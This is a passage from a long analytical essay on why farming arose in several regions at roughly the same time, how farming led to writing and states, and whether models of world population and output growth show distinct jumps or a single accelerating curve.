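| South India | 5,000 (millet) | 3,200 |
| Eastern United States | 5,000 (squash, sunflower) | None before colonisation |

The list is not settled. Fuller's group think there may have been more than 20 centres of domestication, and the evidence for early states in West Africa and South India is limited.

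In most regions, people grew crops long before they depended on them. People in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by about 4,000 years ago but continued to rely more on wild nuts until after 2,000 years ago. In Mexico, people grew maize for about 5,000 years before they lived in settled villages. In Southwest Asia, by contrast, people lived in more or less permanent settlements before they grew anything.

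Domestication was also slow. The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe and scatter their seeds. A mutant whose ears stay whole would soon die out in the wild, but a farmer who cuts the ears and sows some of the grain will spread it. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) reports that biologists once expected this change to take 20 to 200 years. Genetics seemed to support that estimate, since domestication traits often have a fairly simple genetic basis and should evolve quickly under selection, according to WashU's *Genetic study tackles mystery of slow plant domestications*.

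Ancient plant remains changed the view that people domesticated crops quickly. Purugganan and Fuller (2011), in *Archaeological data reveal slow rates of evolution during plant domestication*, used remains of 11 species from 60 sites. Fuller's group later found that non-shattering ears needed at least 2,000 to 2,500 years to take over, and that crops evolved at about the pace field studies have measured in wild plants and animals. *Early agricultural pathways* concludes that people domesticated the crops of the Near East slowly and in several places, and that no single core area supplied the rest.

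The strength of selection needed for this is easy to calculate. If a gene variant gives an advantage *s* per generation, the time it takes to rise from a share *p*₀ of the plants to a share *p*₁ is roughly

time = (1/*s*) × ln[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀(1 − *p*₁) ]

A variant with a selective advantage of *s* takes 9.2/*s* generations to rise from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, and these cereals have one generation a year. With an advantage of 10 per cent, the change would take 92 years, as the older estimates supposed. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent it takes about 3,000 years, and with 0.1 per cent about 9,000.

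As in Lenski's flasks, even constant selection produces a burst in such a record. A variant with an advantage of 0.3 per cent needs about 3,100 years to rise from one plant in 100,000 to one in ten, but only about 1,500 more to reach nine in ten.

But the strength of selection changed over time. Allaby and colleagues estimated it for each period by comparing sites of different ages. In Chinese rice, the advantage of non-shattering plants was about 0.1 per cent before 5500 BC, rose above 0.3 per cent between 5000 and 4500 BC, and then fell. In wheat and barley, selection was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BC. No known site was occupied throughout the process, so these estimates depend on which sites are assumed to belong to the same line of descent. Allaby's group linked sites in the way that required the least travel and the weakest selection, so the true peaks may have been higher.

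Farmers may have slowed domestication by leaving fields fallow, changing how they harvested, and topping up their seed with wild grain. Einkorn wheat on Cyprus fits this explanation. Its grain size increased about ten times as fast as on the mainland, perhaps because the island crop was cut off from wild einkorn.

Whether this counts as sudden depends on the timescale. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* calls domestication "exceptionally fast" by evolutionary standards, and 3,000 years is only 1.5 per cent of 200,000 years. But it is also more than a hundred human generations, so hardly anyone who took part can have noticed a revolution. Even with closer dating, it remains unclear why so many populations began moving to farming in the same period.

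### Why isolated luck is a poor explanation

If farming needed only a lucky discovery, equally likely at any time in the past 50,000 years, each discovery would have a 23 per cent chance of falling in the last 11,500 years. The chance that all seven on Matranga's list would fall in that period is about one in 30,000. It is far smaller if the discoveries could have happened at any time in the past 200,000 years.

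Something must therefore have raised the chances of farming in several regions at once. It could have been a shared trigger, such as a change of climate. It could also have been that populations everywhere had slowly built up the knowledge or numbers that farming requires, and only this explanation would resemble a cascade.

Population growth is the easier kind of preparation to test, and it can't explain why farming began when it did. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, objected to the idea that hunter-gatherers multiplied until wild food ran short and they had to grow their own, because populations grow much too fast for this. The formula for the spread of a gene also describes a population filling its territory, with the growth rate in place of *s*. A population that starts at 1 per cent of what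 the land can support, and grows by 1 per cent a year when food is plentiful, reaches 99 per cent in about 920 years. Starting with 10,000 people and filling the whole Old World takes about 1,400 years. Hunter-gatherers must therefore have faced population pressure again and again for tens of thousands of years.

Evidence from burials also counts against population pressure as the cause of farming. Bowles and Choi cite studies of ages at death, which suggest that the Levant's population had been level or shrinking for almost 800 years before farming began there. In Europe and North America, the decline before farming lasted even longer.

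The idea that people slowly learned to farm has a similar problem with timing. People with modern abilities lived through some 30,000 years of the last ice age without making much progress towards farming, but the change from ordinary gathering to settled farming in Southwest Asia then took about 4,000 years. Hunter-gatherers had to be experts on plants and animals, so ignorance of plants was not the obstacle. Bowles and Choi point out that many experimented with cultivation without becoming farmers.

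Farming in the Americas is particularly hard to explain by slow local preparation. People had lived there for only a fraction of the time they had lived in Africa or Asia, yet they were growing crops in Peru and Mexico within about 2,500 years of the first farmers in Southwest Asia. Settlers could have brought useful knowledge with them, but a dense population would have had to grow after they arrived.

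### A calmer climate

Richerson and his colleagues proposed that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, unavoidable after it. Ice-age climates were dry and changed sharply within decades. Off the coast of California, sea temperature swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C in the past 11,600 years. Floods and droughts that farmers now face once a century might have come once a decade. Plants also had less carbon dioxide for growth, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the warm period that followed.

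While the climate was unstable, specialising in one crop was risky, because it might do well for twenty years and then fail for ten. Hunter-gatherers could switch to whatever was growing that year, and any progress towards a plant-based diet would be lost when the climate changed again. Richerson's group argue that once the climate settled, groups that got more food from each piece of land outcompeted their neighbours, growing more numerous and displacing or converting them.

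Southwest Asia provides something close to a test of what happens when a warm, stable climate is taken away. During a warm, stable spell that began about 14,500 years ago, the Natufians of the Levant settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. Glacial conditions returned about 12,900 years ago for more than a thousand years, and many Natufians went back to a mobile life. Farming began after the warmth returned. Some archaeologists think instead that the cold spell pushed villagers into planting. That may be true of one place, but about 15 similar cold spells earlier in the ice age had led to no farming anywhere, and most of the later origins of farming followed no such shock.

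The theory has two gaps. The first is that nobody farmed about 125,000 years ago, when the world was also warm. Richerson and colleagues suggested that people of that time did not yet behave in modern ways, but early African evidence of symbols and complex tools makes this less convincing than it was in 2001. They also suggested that the earlier warm period was less stable, but the climate records they had disagreed on this. The second gap is that the starting dates of farming range over more than 6,000 years, and people in California and Australia did not farm until Europeans arrived. A stable climate seems to have made farming possible without determining when it began.

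### Harsh seasons and full granaries

Matranga adds that the climate in some tropical regions had been suitable for farming for tens of thousands of years, yet no one had farmed there. He argues that a greater contrast between seasons led to farming. By 12,000 years ago, slow shifts in the earth's orbit and tilt had made seasonal differences in sunlight in the northern hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Wild food became plentiful in one season and scarce in another, and some people responded by storing food and settling beside it.

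Matranga's model has a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley has no food in summer, but in winter it provides γ units more than the hill. A band that moves between them eats 1 + σ in summer and 1 − σ + γ in winter. A band that settles on the hill can store food and eat one unit each season. People prefer an even diet, which Matranga represents by having them choose the way of life with the larger product of summer and winter food.

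Let γ be 0.3. When σ is 0.6, the mobile band eats 1.6 and 0.7 units in the two seasons. The product is 1.12, more than the settlers' 1, so the band keeps moving. When σ rises to 0.8, it eats 1.8 and 0.5 units, with a product of 0.9, so it settles, even though its annual total falls from 2.3 units to 2. The band switches at a σ of about 0.72, so a slow change in the seasons can cause an abrupt change in how people live.

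Skeletons broadly match the prediction that farmers had less food but fewer famines. Hunter-gatherers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and 11 Harris lines, which are traces left in the long bones when childhood growth stopped and then caught up. The farmers who followed were about three centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines. Of the seven populations with such counts, five show a marked fall in Harris lines, one no clear change, and one a slight rise.

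Matranga also tested the idea on a simulated history of the world's climate, divided into large squares and 500-year periods. A place with no difference between summer and winter temperatures had about a one in 20,000 chance of inventing farming in any one period. The chance was one in 2,600 with average seasonality and one in 700 where the seasons differed by a further 8°C. Among places that either invented or adopted farming, the same extra 8°C was associated with farming starting 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier.

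However, these figures rest on only seven inventions of farming. When Matranga left out places that never took up farming, seasonality no longer had a significant effect on where people invented it, although it still predicted when they settled. His sequence of settling, storing and then planting fits the Middle East, northern China and the Sahel well, but in Mexico people grew crops before they settled. Storage may have been one route to farming, but it can't have been the only one.

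### Who owns the harvest

Bowles and Choi start from the puzzle that early farming seems to have been hard work for little return. They compared 15 crops grown with simple methods against the food collected by five hunter-gatherer groups. The crops yielded only 63 per cent as many calories per hour of labour. Farming saved land, but land was plentiful. Because these groups are recent, the comparison is indirect, but it agrees with the shorter skeletons.

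Their explanation is that farming depends on property rights. Most mobile hunter-gatherers share large amounts of food with the whole group, which makes sense when nobody can be sure of a kill. Under the same rule, a farmer would work for months and keep only one share of the grain. Suppose a field yields ten units of food for four units' worth of effort, while foraging yields three units after subtracting effort. If a share *q* of the neighbours respect the farmer's claim and the rest take their part of the crop, farming yields more than foraging only when 10*q* − 4 is more than 3, so more than 70 per cent must respect the claim. One household can't change the custom by itself, even if the change would leave everyone better off.

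Farming in turn makes ownership easier. People can guard a field, a pen of goats or a bin of grain because it stays in one place, but nobody can fence in a migrating herd. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (Bowles and Choi, 2013), farming and property therefore arise together. NPR's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports that farming evolved only in simulated groups that recognised private property, and that farming and private property then helped each other spread. Bowles called the idea an informed theory.

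In their later article, Bowles and Choi suggest that settled hunter-gatherers who already owned houses and stores took the first step. Their property would have made farming possible, and farming would then have strengthened property, in a short cascade. But ownership leaves few traces before written records. Signs of private storage and household plots appear with early farming, so it is hard to tell whether property or farming came first.

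In a survey of 870 small-scale societies from recent times, about 23 per cent got no more than 15 per cent of their food from farming and herding, and another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent. This suggests two stable ways of life with few societies between them, though the gap is modest. If societies were spread evenly, 30 per cent would get between 35 and 65 per cent of their food from farming and herding, and the actual figure is 21 per cent. People in Mexico and eastern North America also combined a few crops with wild food for thousands of years, so mixing the two was not especially unstable.

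The absence of farming in Australia fits several theories. Much of the land suits crops that people grew in nearby New Guinea. Bowles and Choi attribute the absence to a lack of suitable property rights, while Matranga attributes it to the southern hemisphere having missed the increase in seasonality.

Climate best explains the shared timing, because it is the only candidate that changed everywhere at about the right time and for which the evidence does not come from the farmers themselves. Storage and property better explain why some populations responded and others did not. Hunter-gatherers had always experimented with plants in their everyday lives. In the terms of a cascade, the change in climate made this existing kind of search start to yield benefits, but did not make people search harder.

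### From farming to writing in Mesopotamia

Yudkowsky's chain begins with farming leading to trade, but trade came first. People were moving stone over long distances in the Upper Palaeolithic, and Natufian villagers obtained volcanic glass from Anatolia before anyone grew crops. Farming may well have increased trade.

Debt is a more plausible consequence of farming. Farmers work for months before they harvest anything, and a family whose harvest fails cannot repay borrowed grain until the following year. But people in a village hardly need written records of who owes what. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* argues that reputation is enough to make people keep agreements in closely connected communities, and that enforcement by a coercive third party became widespread only with centralised states, about 5,000 years ago.

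The oldest known written tablets from Mesopotamia come from the city of Uruk and are about 5,300 years old, some 6,000 years younger than the first domesticated cereals in the region. Most are accounts of grain, beer, animals and workers. Scribes took at least another five centuries to develop a script that could record ordinary sentences. Yudkowsky was therefore right that writing there grew out of bookkeeping, but it was mainly temples and other large institutions that kept the accounts, and they recorded deliveries and rations more than debts between farmers.

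The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat proposed a link that would fill much of the 6,000-year gap. Small clay cones, discs and balls appear in Southwest Asia about 10,000 years ago, not long after the first crops. She argued that they were counters and that each shape stood for an amount of a particular good. In the centuries before writing, officials enclosed such tokens in hollow clay balls and sometimes pressed marks into the outside to show what was inside. Anyone who could read the marks did not need to break the ball, and a flat tablet with the same marks could serve the same purpose.

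The later steps from tokens to writing are well supported, because some clay balls survive with tokens inside and marks outside, and the number signs on early tablets resemble those marks. The earlier steps are much more doubtful. Plain clay shapes could have been gaming pieces or something else, and few of them clearly match the later signs for goods. Officials in the Assyrian empire still used tokens more than 2,000 years after writing began, which suggests that tokens were a separate tool and not just an early form of writing. Sealed tokens may have led to tablets over a short period, but a continuous development from the first farmers' tokens to writing is unproven.

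### Farmers without writing

Much of the Mesopotamian sequence was particular to that region. In China, the oldest known writing consists mostly of questions that diviners put to the spirits. It dates from about 3,250 years ago, several centuries after the first state. Earlier accounts on bamboo or silk could have rotted away, so the order there is uncertain. Many of the earliest inscriptions in Mexico and its neighbours record dates and names. New Guinea's farmers grew crops for at least 7,000 years without developing either writing or a state.

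The Inca empire departed from this sequence at a different point, governing about ten million people in the early sixteenth century without any writing that scholars can recognise. Its officials used knotted cords called khipu to record censuses and the labour and goods that communities owed. The type and position of each knot represented a number in base ten. Some khipu may also have recorded stories or names, but nobody has been able to read them. A large state evidently needed records but could keep them without writing.

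People in at least three farming regions invented writing, but no hunter-gatherer society is known to have done so. Farming was therefore probably necessary for writing, but far from sufficient. Record-keeping is more closely connected to governing large numbers of people, since the accounts in Uruk and the cords in Peru both served a state.

### What came between crops and states

States arose long after farming did. In Bowles and Choi's table, the gap between the first domesticated crops and the first state ranges from 1,800 years in South India to 7,800 in Peru. These dates rule out the idea that rulers forced people to farm, at least in the places where farming began.

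Lasting inequality of wealth also came late, at least four millennia after farming. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, found that marked inequality occurred in western Eurasia between 11,700 and 5,300 years ago but was rare and did not last. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, associates the first intricate division of labour with the city-states of Mesopotamia. Yudkowsky credited specialisation with much of later progress, and he may have been right about its importance, but it too came thousands of years after the first crops. A surplus alone can hardly explain it, since early farmers worked harder than foragers and seem to have eaten less.

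Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argued in 2022 that the rise of states depended on how easily someone could take farmers' food. Cereals ripen at the same time, and farmers have to harvest them together and store them for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until a family wants it and rots soon after they dig it up. Using several datasets covering thousands of years, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali found that growing cereals led to more hierarchical societies. They found no similar effect for the productivity of the land, although a common explanation for states is that better farming produced a surplus that could support rulers.

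New Guinea, with its yams, bananas and taro, fits this well. The Andes fit if we count freeze-dried potatoes, which keep for years, as well as maize. But storable grain can't have been enough to produce states either, because people in Southwest Asia grew it for about 6,000 years before the first state. States also promoted grain farming, since later states made their subjects grow cereals because cereals were easy to tax.

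### Tests on hundreds of past societies

Researchers have tried to look beyond individual cases by using Seshat, a database of more than 400 past polities, or politically independent units, from 30 sampling locations around the world. Studies of social complexity commonly use 51 of its variables, which cover features such as population, levels of government, writing and money.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for the order in which these features developed. They found that societies at first mainly grew in population, territory and layers of administration. Beyond a certain size, they mainly changed how they handled information and exchange, for example through writing and money. Once they passed a second threshold, in handling information, they mainly grew in size again.

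This is the best quantitative support for a step in the chain, because it suggests that better records made larger states possible. But it also has states growing before most of the improvement in records, whereas Yudkowsky's version has farmers' debts creating the need for writing. Even if the steps usually came in the same order, that does not prove that one caused the next. Societies that wrote also left more evidence about themselves, which could make them look more complex in every other respect.

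In 2022, Peter Turchin and colleagues tested causes more directly by using Seshat to see which conditions in one period predicted an increase in complexity in the next. They compared 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best predictor was more productive farming combined with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Writing and trade may have helped societies grow, but on this evidence war was the stronger cause. War between states also acts as selection, because the losers disappear or copy the winners.

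With so many combinations, some model was bound to fit well, though it might have been harder to understand than this one. A more basic weakness is that later polities inherit a great deal from earlier ones in the same place, so 400 polities from 30 locations provide far fewer than 400 independent cases. Missing evidence is another problem. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a Seshat article about the origin of moralising gods after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing information as evidence that such gods were absent.

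Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, used a different statistical method on Seshat data and largely reproduced earlier findings. This is some evidence that the findings don't depend on the method, but any mistakes in the data would have affected both analyses. Few tests are independent of Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the database.

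### People, land and the pace of search

It is reasonable to assume that search effort was steady when farming began. Populations in the Levant were not growing at the time, and Richerson and colleagues knew of no proposal that people had become generally more inventive at the end of the ice age. If they are right, a roughly constant amount of experimenting started to yield much more because the climate had changed. The apparent jump would then have come from an outside trigger rather than from more effort.

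Search effort soon rose, because farming made populations denser. Settled mothers could have children at shorter intervals, and a hectare of early European wheat provided more than two thirds of the calories a family of five needed. Hunter-gatherers used about 60 square kilometres for five people, around 4,000 times the land the family would have needed to live on wheat alone. Richerson's group add that inventions which raise the food supply soon lead to population growth, so the pressure to invent returns. This feedback operated throughout the thousands of years between the first crops and the first tablets.

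The selection of crops was uneven too, as the threefold rise in rice shows. Farmers were probably not trying to breed better plants at that stage, and the change may have come from a new way of harvesting or sowing. Some gains in yield also created work and new problems for farmers to solve. Ears that no longer shattered had to be threshed, and densely planted fields needed manure.

Good evidence supports the links from a stable climate to farming, from farming to denser populations, and between large states and systematic records. Property and storage probably helped some groups to become farmers. The claim that farmers' debts led to writing has the least support, because even in Mesopotamia the earliest accounts belonged mostly to institutions that arose thousands of years after farming began.

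## World population and output over the long run

Farming let more people live on the same land, and industry later raised what each person produced. Both changes should show up in estimates of world population and output. Some economists see separate jumps in these estimates, with growth settling at a new rate after each one. Others see a single curve of steadily accelerating growth, with the farming and industrial revolutions as only small deviations from it.

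### Three growth modes

The growth rates Hanson used in the 2008 debate come from his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a regular interval. He used 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the present. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who combined population estimates with modern figures for income per head. For earlier periods, DeLong calculated income per head from the rate of population growth, using a relationship that, according to Hanson (2000), seems to hold at the low incomes of about 1850 to 1950. The output figures for those earlier periods are therefore derived mostly from population estimates.

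| Mode | Doubling time | Year it overtook the previous mode | Growth compared with the previous mode | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times faster | About 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times faster | About 430 years |

Hanson joined each mode to the next with the formula

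output = (*old*^*a* + *new*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *old* and *new* each grow at their own constant rate, and a larger *a* makes the transition sharper. The best fit put *a* at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other. The last column of the table follows from these values. It gives the time the growth rate needed to cover the middle four fifths of its rise.

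Even in Hanson's account, then, the apparent jumps are gradual transitions. The transition to industry runs from about 1806 to 2234, so growth has not yet reached its full industrial rate. His curve implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

Total growth can jump even when each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose one sector makes up 1 per cent of output and grows by 4 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 0.1 per cent. Total growth starts at about 0.14 per cent a year. Some 120 years later, the fast sector makes up half the economy and total growth has reached 2 per cent. Hanson found a possible example of such a sector in scientific journals, whose number doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

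This leaves open why the fast sector did not start earlier. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, which would be a threshold that earlier growth had to cross. Alternatively, he suggested that a larger economy has more chances to discover a new mode, which would be feedback.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he also tested his growth modes against prehistory. He predicted that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. The staggered African evidence supports his view that there was no such revolution. But an acceleration lasting 95,000 years is hard to reconcile with his own fitted curve, in which the transition to farming took about 2,400 years.

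### More people, more ideas

The best-known single-curve account is Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves faster in a larger population. Better technology then feeds more people, and the population grows until income per head falls back to its old level. *WEEK 2*, a set of course notes by DeLong (2026), likewise describes 5000 BC to AD 1500 as a time when better technology led to more people rather than better lives.

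If land earns a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. In symbols, with *P* for population and *g* for each person's inventiveness:

growth rate of technology = *gP*

growth rate of population = *gP* / (land's share of output) = *kP*

The increase in population each year is its growth rate times its size, or *kP*². It follows that 1/*P* falls by the same amount, *k*, every year:

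1/*P* = 1/*P*₀ − *kt*

This straight line reaches zero when *t* is 1/(*kP*₀), and at that moment *P* becomes infinite. Suppose a population of ten million would reach that point in 10,000 years. It would grow to 20 million after 5,000 years, 100 million after 9,000, a billion after 9,900 and ten billion after 9,990. On a graph tall enough to show ten billion, the curve of *P* is almost flat for more than nine tenths of the period and then rises steeply, although *k* never changes.

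Ordinary exponential growth doubles a quantity at fixed intervals, but if the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity's size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. More generally, if the growth rate rises with size to the power *B*, each doubling takes 1/2^*B* times as long as the last. For any *B* above zero, however small, infinitely many doublings would take a finite total time.

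In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of this kind and predicted, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in the late 1960s. Kremer attributes the slowdown to people becoming rich enough to want fewer children, which broke the second half of the loop.

For earlier periods, Kremer's prediction matches his data quite well. Population grew by an average of less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then to AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Over the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

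He also had a test that compared separate regions instead of relying on a single world total. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
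| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of mainland Australia. On Flinders Island, which is very roughly a hundredth the size of Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

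This is suggestive, but there are only a few regions, and a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate. The model's figure for the population of the Americas is also less than a sixth of Kremer's own estimate.

### Adding chance to the curve

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman turned the single curve into a random process, in which wars, plagues and lucky inventions move output off its expected path and affect later growth. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling takes roughly a third less time than the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a range equivalent to a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75.

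Roodman used his model to simulate history repeatedly from 10,000 BC. In one of the first 20 runs, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. In the model, the timing of the industrial takeoff depended heavily on luck.

Roodman also checked whether the takeoff was too abrupt for the model. He fitted the curve to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date, output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the probability of three such results in a row somewhere among his 14 test dates would be about 1 per cent. Output since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts. Although the curve otherwise fits well, Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably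 did break with the past.

### How good are the early figures?

Most of the evidence for a long acceleration before 1700 comes from population figures that may be little better than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He favours the view that growth instead changed character once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

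The main series also share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the period before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used the same atlas, DeLong used Kremer, and Hanson used DeLong.

Independent sources can differ widely. For 4000 BC, the atlas gives 7 million people, while Edward Deevey estimates 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, population grew rapidly between 8000 and 4000 BC and then less than a sixth as fast for the next 4,000 years, which looks much more like a step than a smooth acceleration.

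An error in one population estimate could account for the apparent acceleration in growth between the first farmers and 1500. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent after it. If the true figure for AD 1 were 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, growth would instead fall from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. The published estimates for AD 1 listed in Kremer's appendix range from 133 to 300 million.

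Even less data supports Hanson's foraging mode. Before 10,000 BC his series has only two points, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The first comes from genetic evidence, and a commenter on Garfinkel's post warned that genetic methods measure something that can shrink while the actual population grows. These two points and the endpoint at 10,000 BC are too few to show that growth was steady for two million years.

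Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors should hide the pattern he found, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look faster. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have believed that population grew in bursts separated by plateaus, so their guesses should not have favoured his curve. These are good answers to the charge that the data were biased in his favour, but they do not make the early figures informative.

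When Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700, the exponent relating the population growth rate to population size came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of 0 would mean a constant growth rate, and Kremer's model requires an exponent of 1. Giving more weight to longer intervals raised the estimate clearly above 0, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Roodman objected that any exponent above 0 still gives accelerating growth, so rejecting Kremer's value does not rule out a single accelerating curve.

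Garfinkel also looked at studies that infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. Many show a sharp rise around the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or decline. Paul Christiano, who had commented on drafts, distrusted the method because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. He added that a model with three separate growth rates needs more parameters than a single curve and fits the well-documented period after 1500 poorly. He thought discarding the early data should make people less certain, but no more inclined to think that growth came in jumps.

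Garfinkel's best argument for a break, which doesn't depend on the early totals, is that if large populations drive invention, it is odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than China, which had perhaps 30 times as many people and comparable technology. He thinks barriers such as poor institutions and dependence on plants and animals for energy held growth down until something removed them. A defender of the single curve can reply that takeoffs in Roodman's simulations easily arrive centuries early or late, so Britain's lead could be luck. That is possible, but it would make the curve nearly useless for explaining the Industrial Revolution, which is the event that most needs explaining.

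The economic historian Anton Howes added that totals can hide large improvements. A dramatic advance in manufacturing would hardly have shown in world output in 1300, because most of the economy was farming, but the same advance in 1850 would have looked like a jump.

### New things from combinations of old ones

Another family of models attributes growth to combinations of goods rather than to population. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) assume that anyone tinkering with existing goods has a fixed chance of turning one or more of them into something better, as when a glider and an engine are combined to make an aeroplane. In the model, the number of goods grows slowly for a very long time and then explodes. Koppl and colleagues call this a deflationary explanation of the Industrial Revolution because it needs no special cause.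 On their account, the same process had been running for at least 200,000 years, and it was largely an accident that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, worked out the mathematics of a random version. Each group of *i* existing items yields a new item at a rate of *α*^*i*, so larger groups succeed less often. Adding up all the groups that *n* items can form gives

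new items per unit of time = (1 + *α*)^*n* − 1

The average wait for the next item is one divided by this rate, and the expected time to the explosion is the sum of all the average waits. With ten items and *α* at 0.01, the rate is 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.105, so the first new item takes about 9.6 units of time on average. Later waits shrink so quickly that the infinite sum is only 241.7 units. The time to the explosion has a standard deviation of 12.3 units.

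| Number of items | Average time when reached | New items per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 67 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 147 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 195 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 227 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 241.0 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 241.7 | About 21,000 |

Reaching the first hundred items takes four fifths of the time. The date of the explosion is fairly predictable here because it depends on many separate waits rather than one rare discovery. Losses make the explosion less certain. When Steel and colleagues gave each item a 1 per cent chance of disappearing per unit of time, seven of ten runs exploded and three lost everything.

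### If the number of trials were capped

Search effort rises without limit in these models, because they assume that people keep trying every combination of items, and each new item roughly doubles the number of combinations. Ten items form 1,023 groups, 20 form about a million, and 100 form more than 10³⁰. The models resemble steady optimisation only in that the chance that any given combination works never changes.

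In a version of the model that combines items only in pairs, growth depends heavily on how many pairs people can try. Ten items form 45 pairs. If people try every pair once per unit of time, and each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a new item, the expected time until the number of items becomes infinite is about 222 units. If people can manage only 45 trials per unit of time, however many pairs exist, a new item arrives about every 22 units, and they have about 20 items after 222 units. Growth is then linear, so the percentage growth rate falls over time.

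With a cap on trials, growth in the number of items can accelerate only if the average trial becomes more likely to succeed. Yield rises in this way in a cascade, but the combinatorial models include no such rise. Yudkowsky made the related point that possible combinations soon outnumber the people who could explore them.

A more realistic cap would rise with population, since each person can try only so many things. If new items also feed more people, the result is Kremer's loop. Kremer showed that the loop still accelerates if each invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, however advanced technology already is. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so feedback alone is enough to accelerate growth, even if discoveries get no easier.

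### What a good fit can prove

Several incompatible explanations fit the long-run record closely. Hanson's three modes differ from the data by an average of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola, the kind of curve in Kremer's model. Kremer's population figures account for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) reports that a very simple model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and output between AD 1 and 1973.

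Such figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Kremer rightly pointed out that not every rising quantity would do as well as population, since the calendar year, for instance, explains almost nothing. But Garfinkel showed that a series with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 per cent a year afterwards would also pass the test for accelerating growth. Roodman added that any curve can fit unless someone specifies how large the errors may be and whether each error may depend on the last.

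Koppl and colleagues' fit to world output since AD 1 is even weaker evidence. They fed the actual population into their model, and its rise from 170 million to more than seven billion would have raised output at least twelvefold even if nobody had invented anything. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the output curve could also come from an ordinary process whose rate of invention rose for outside reasons over a century or two.

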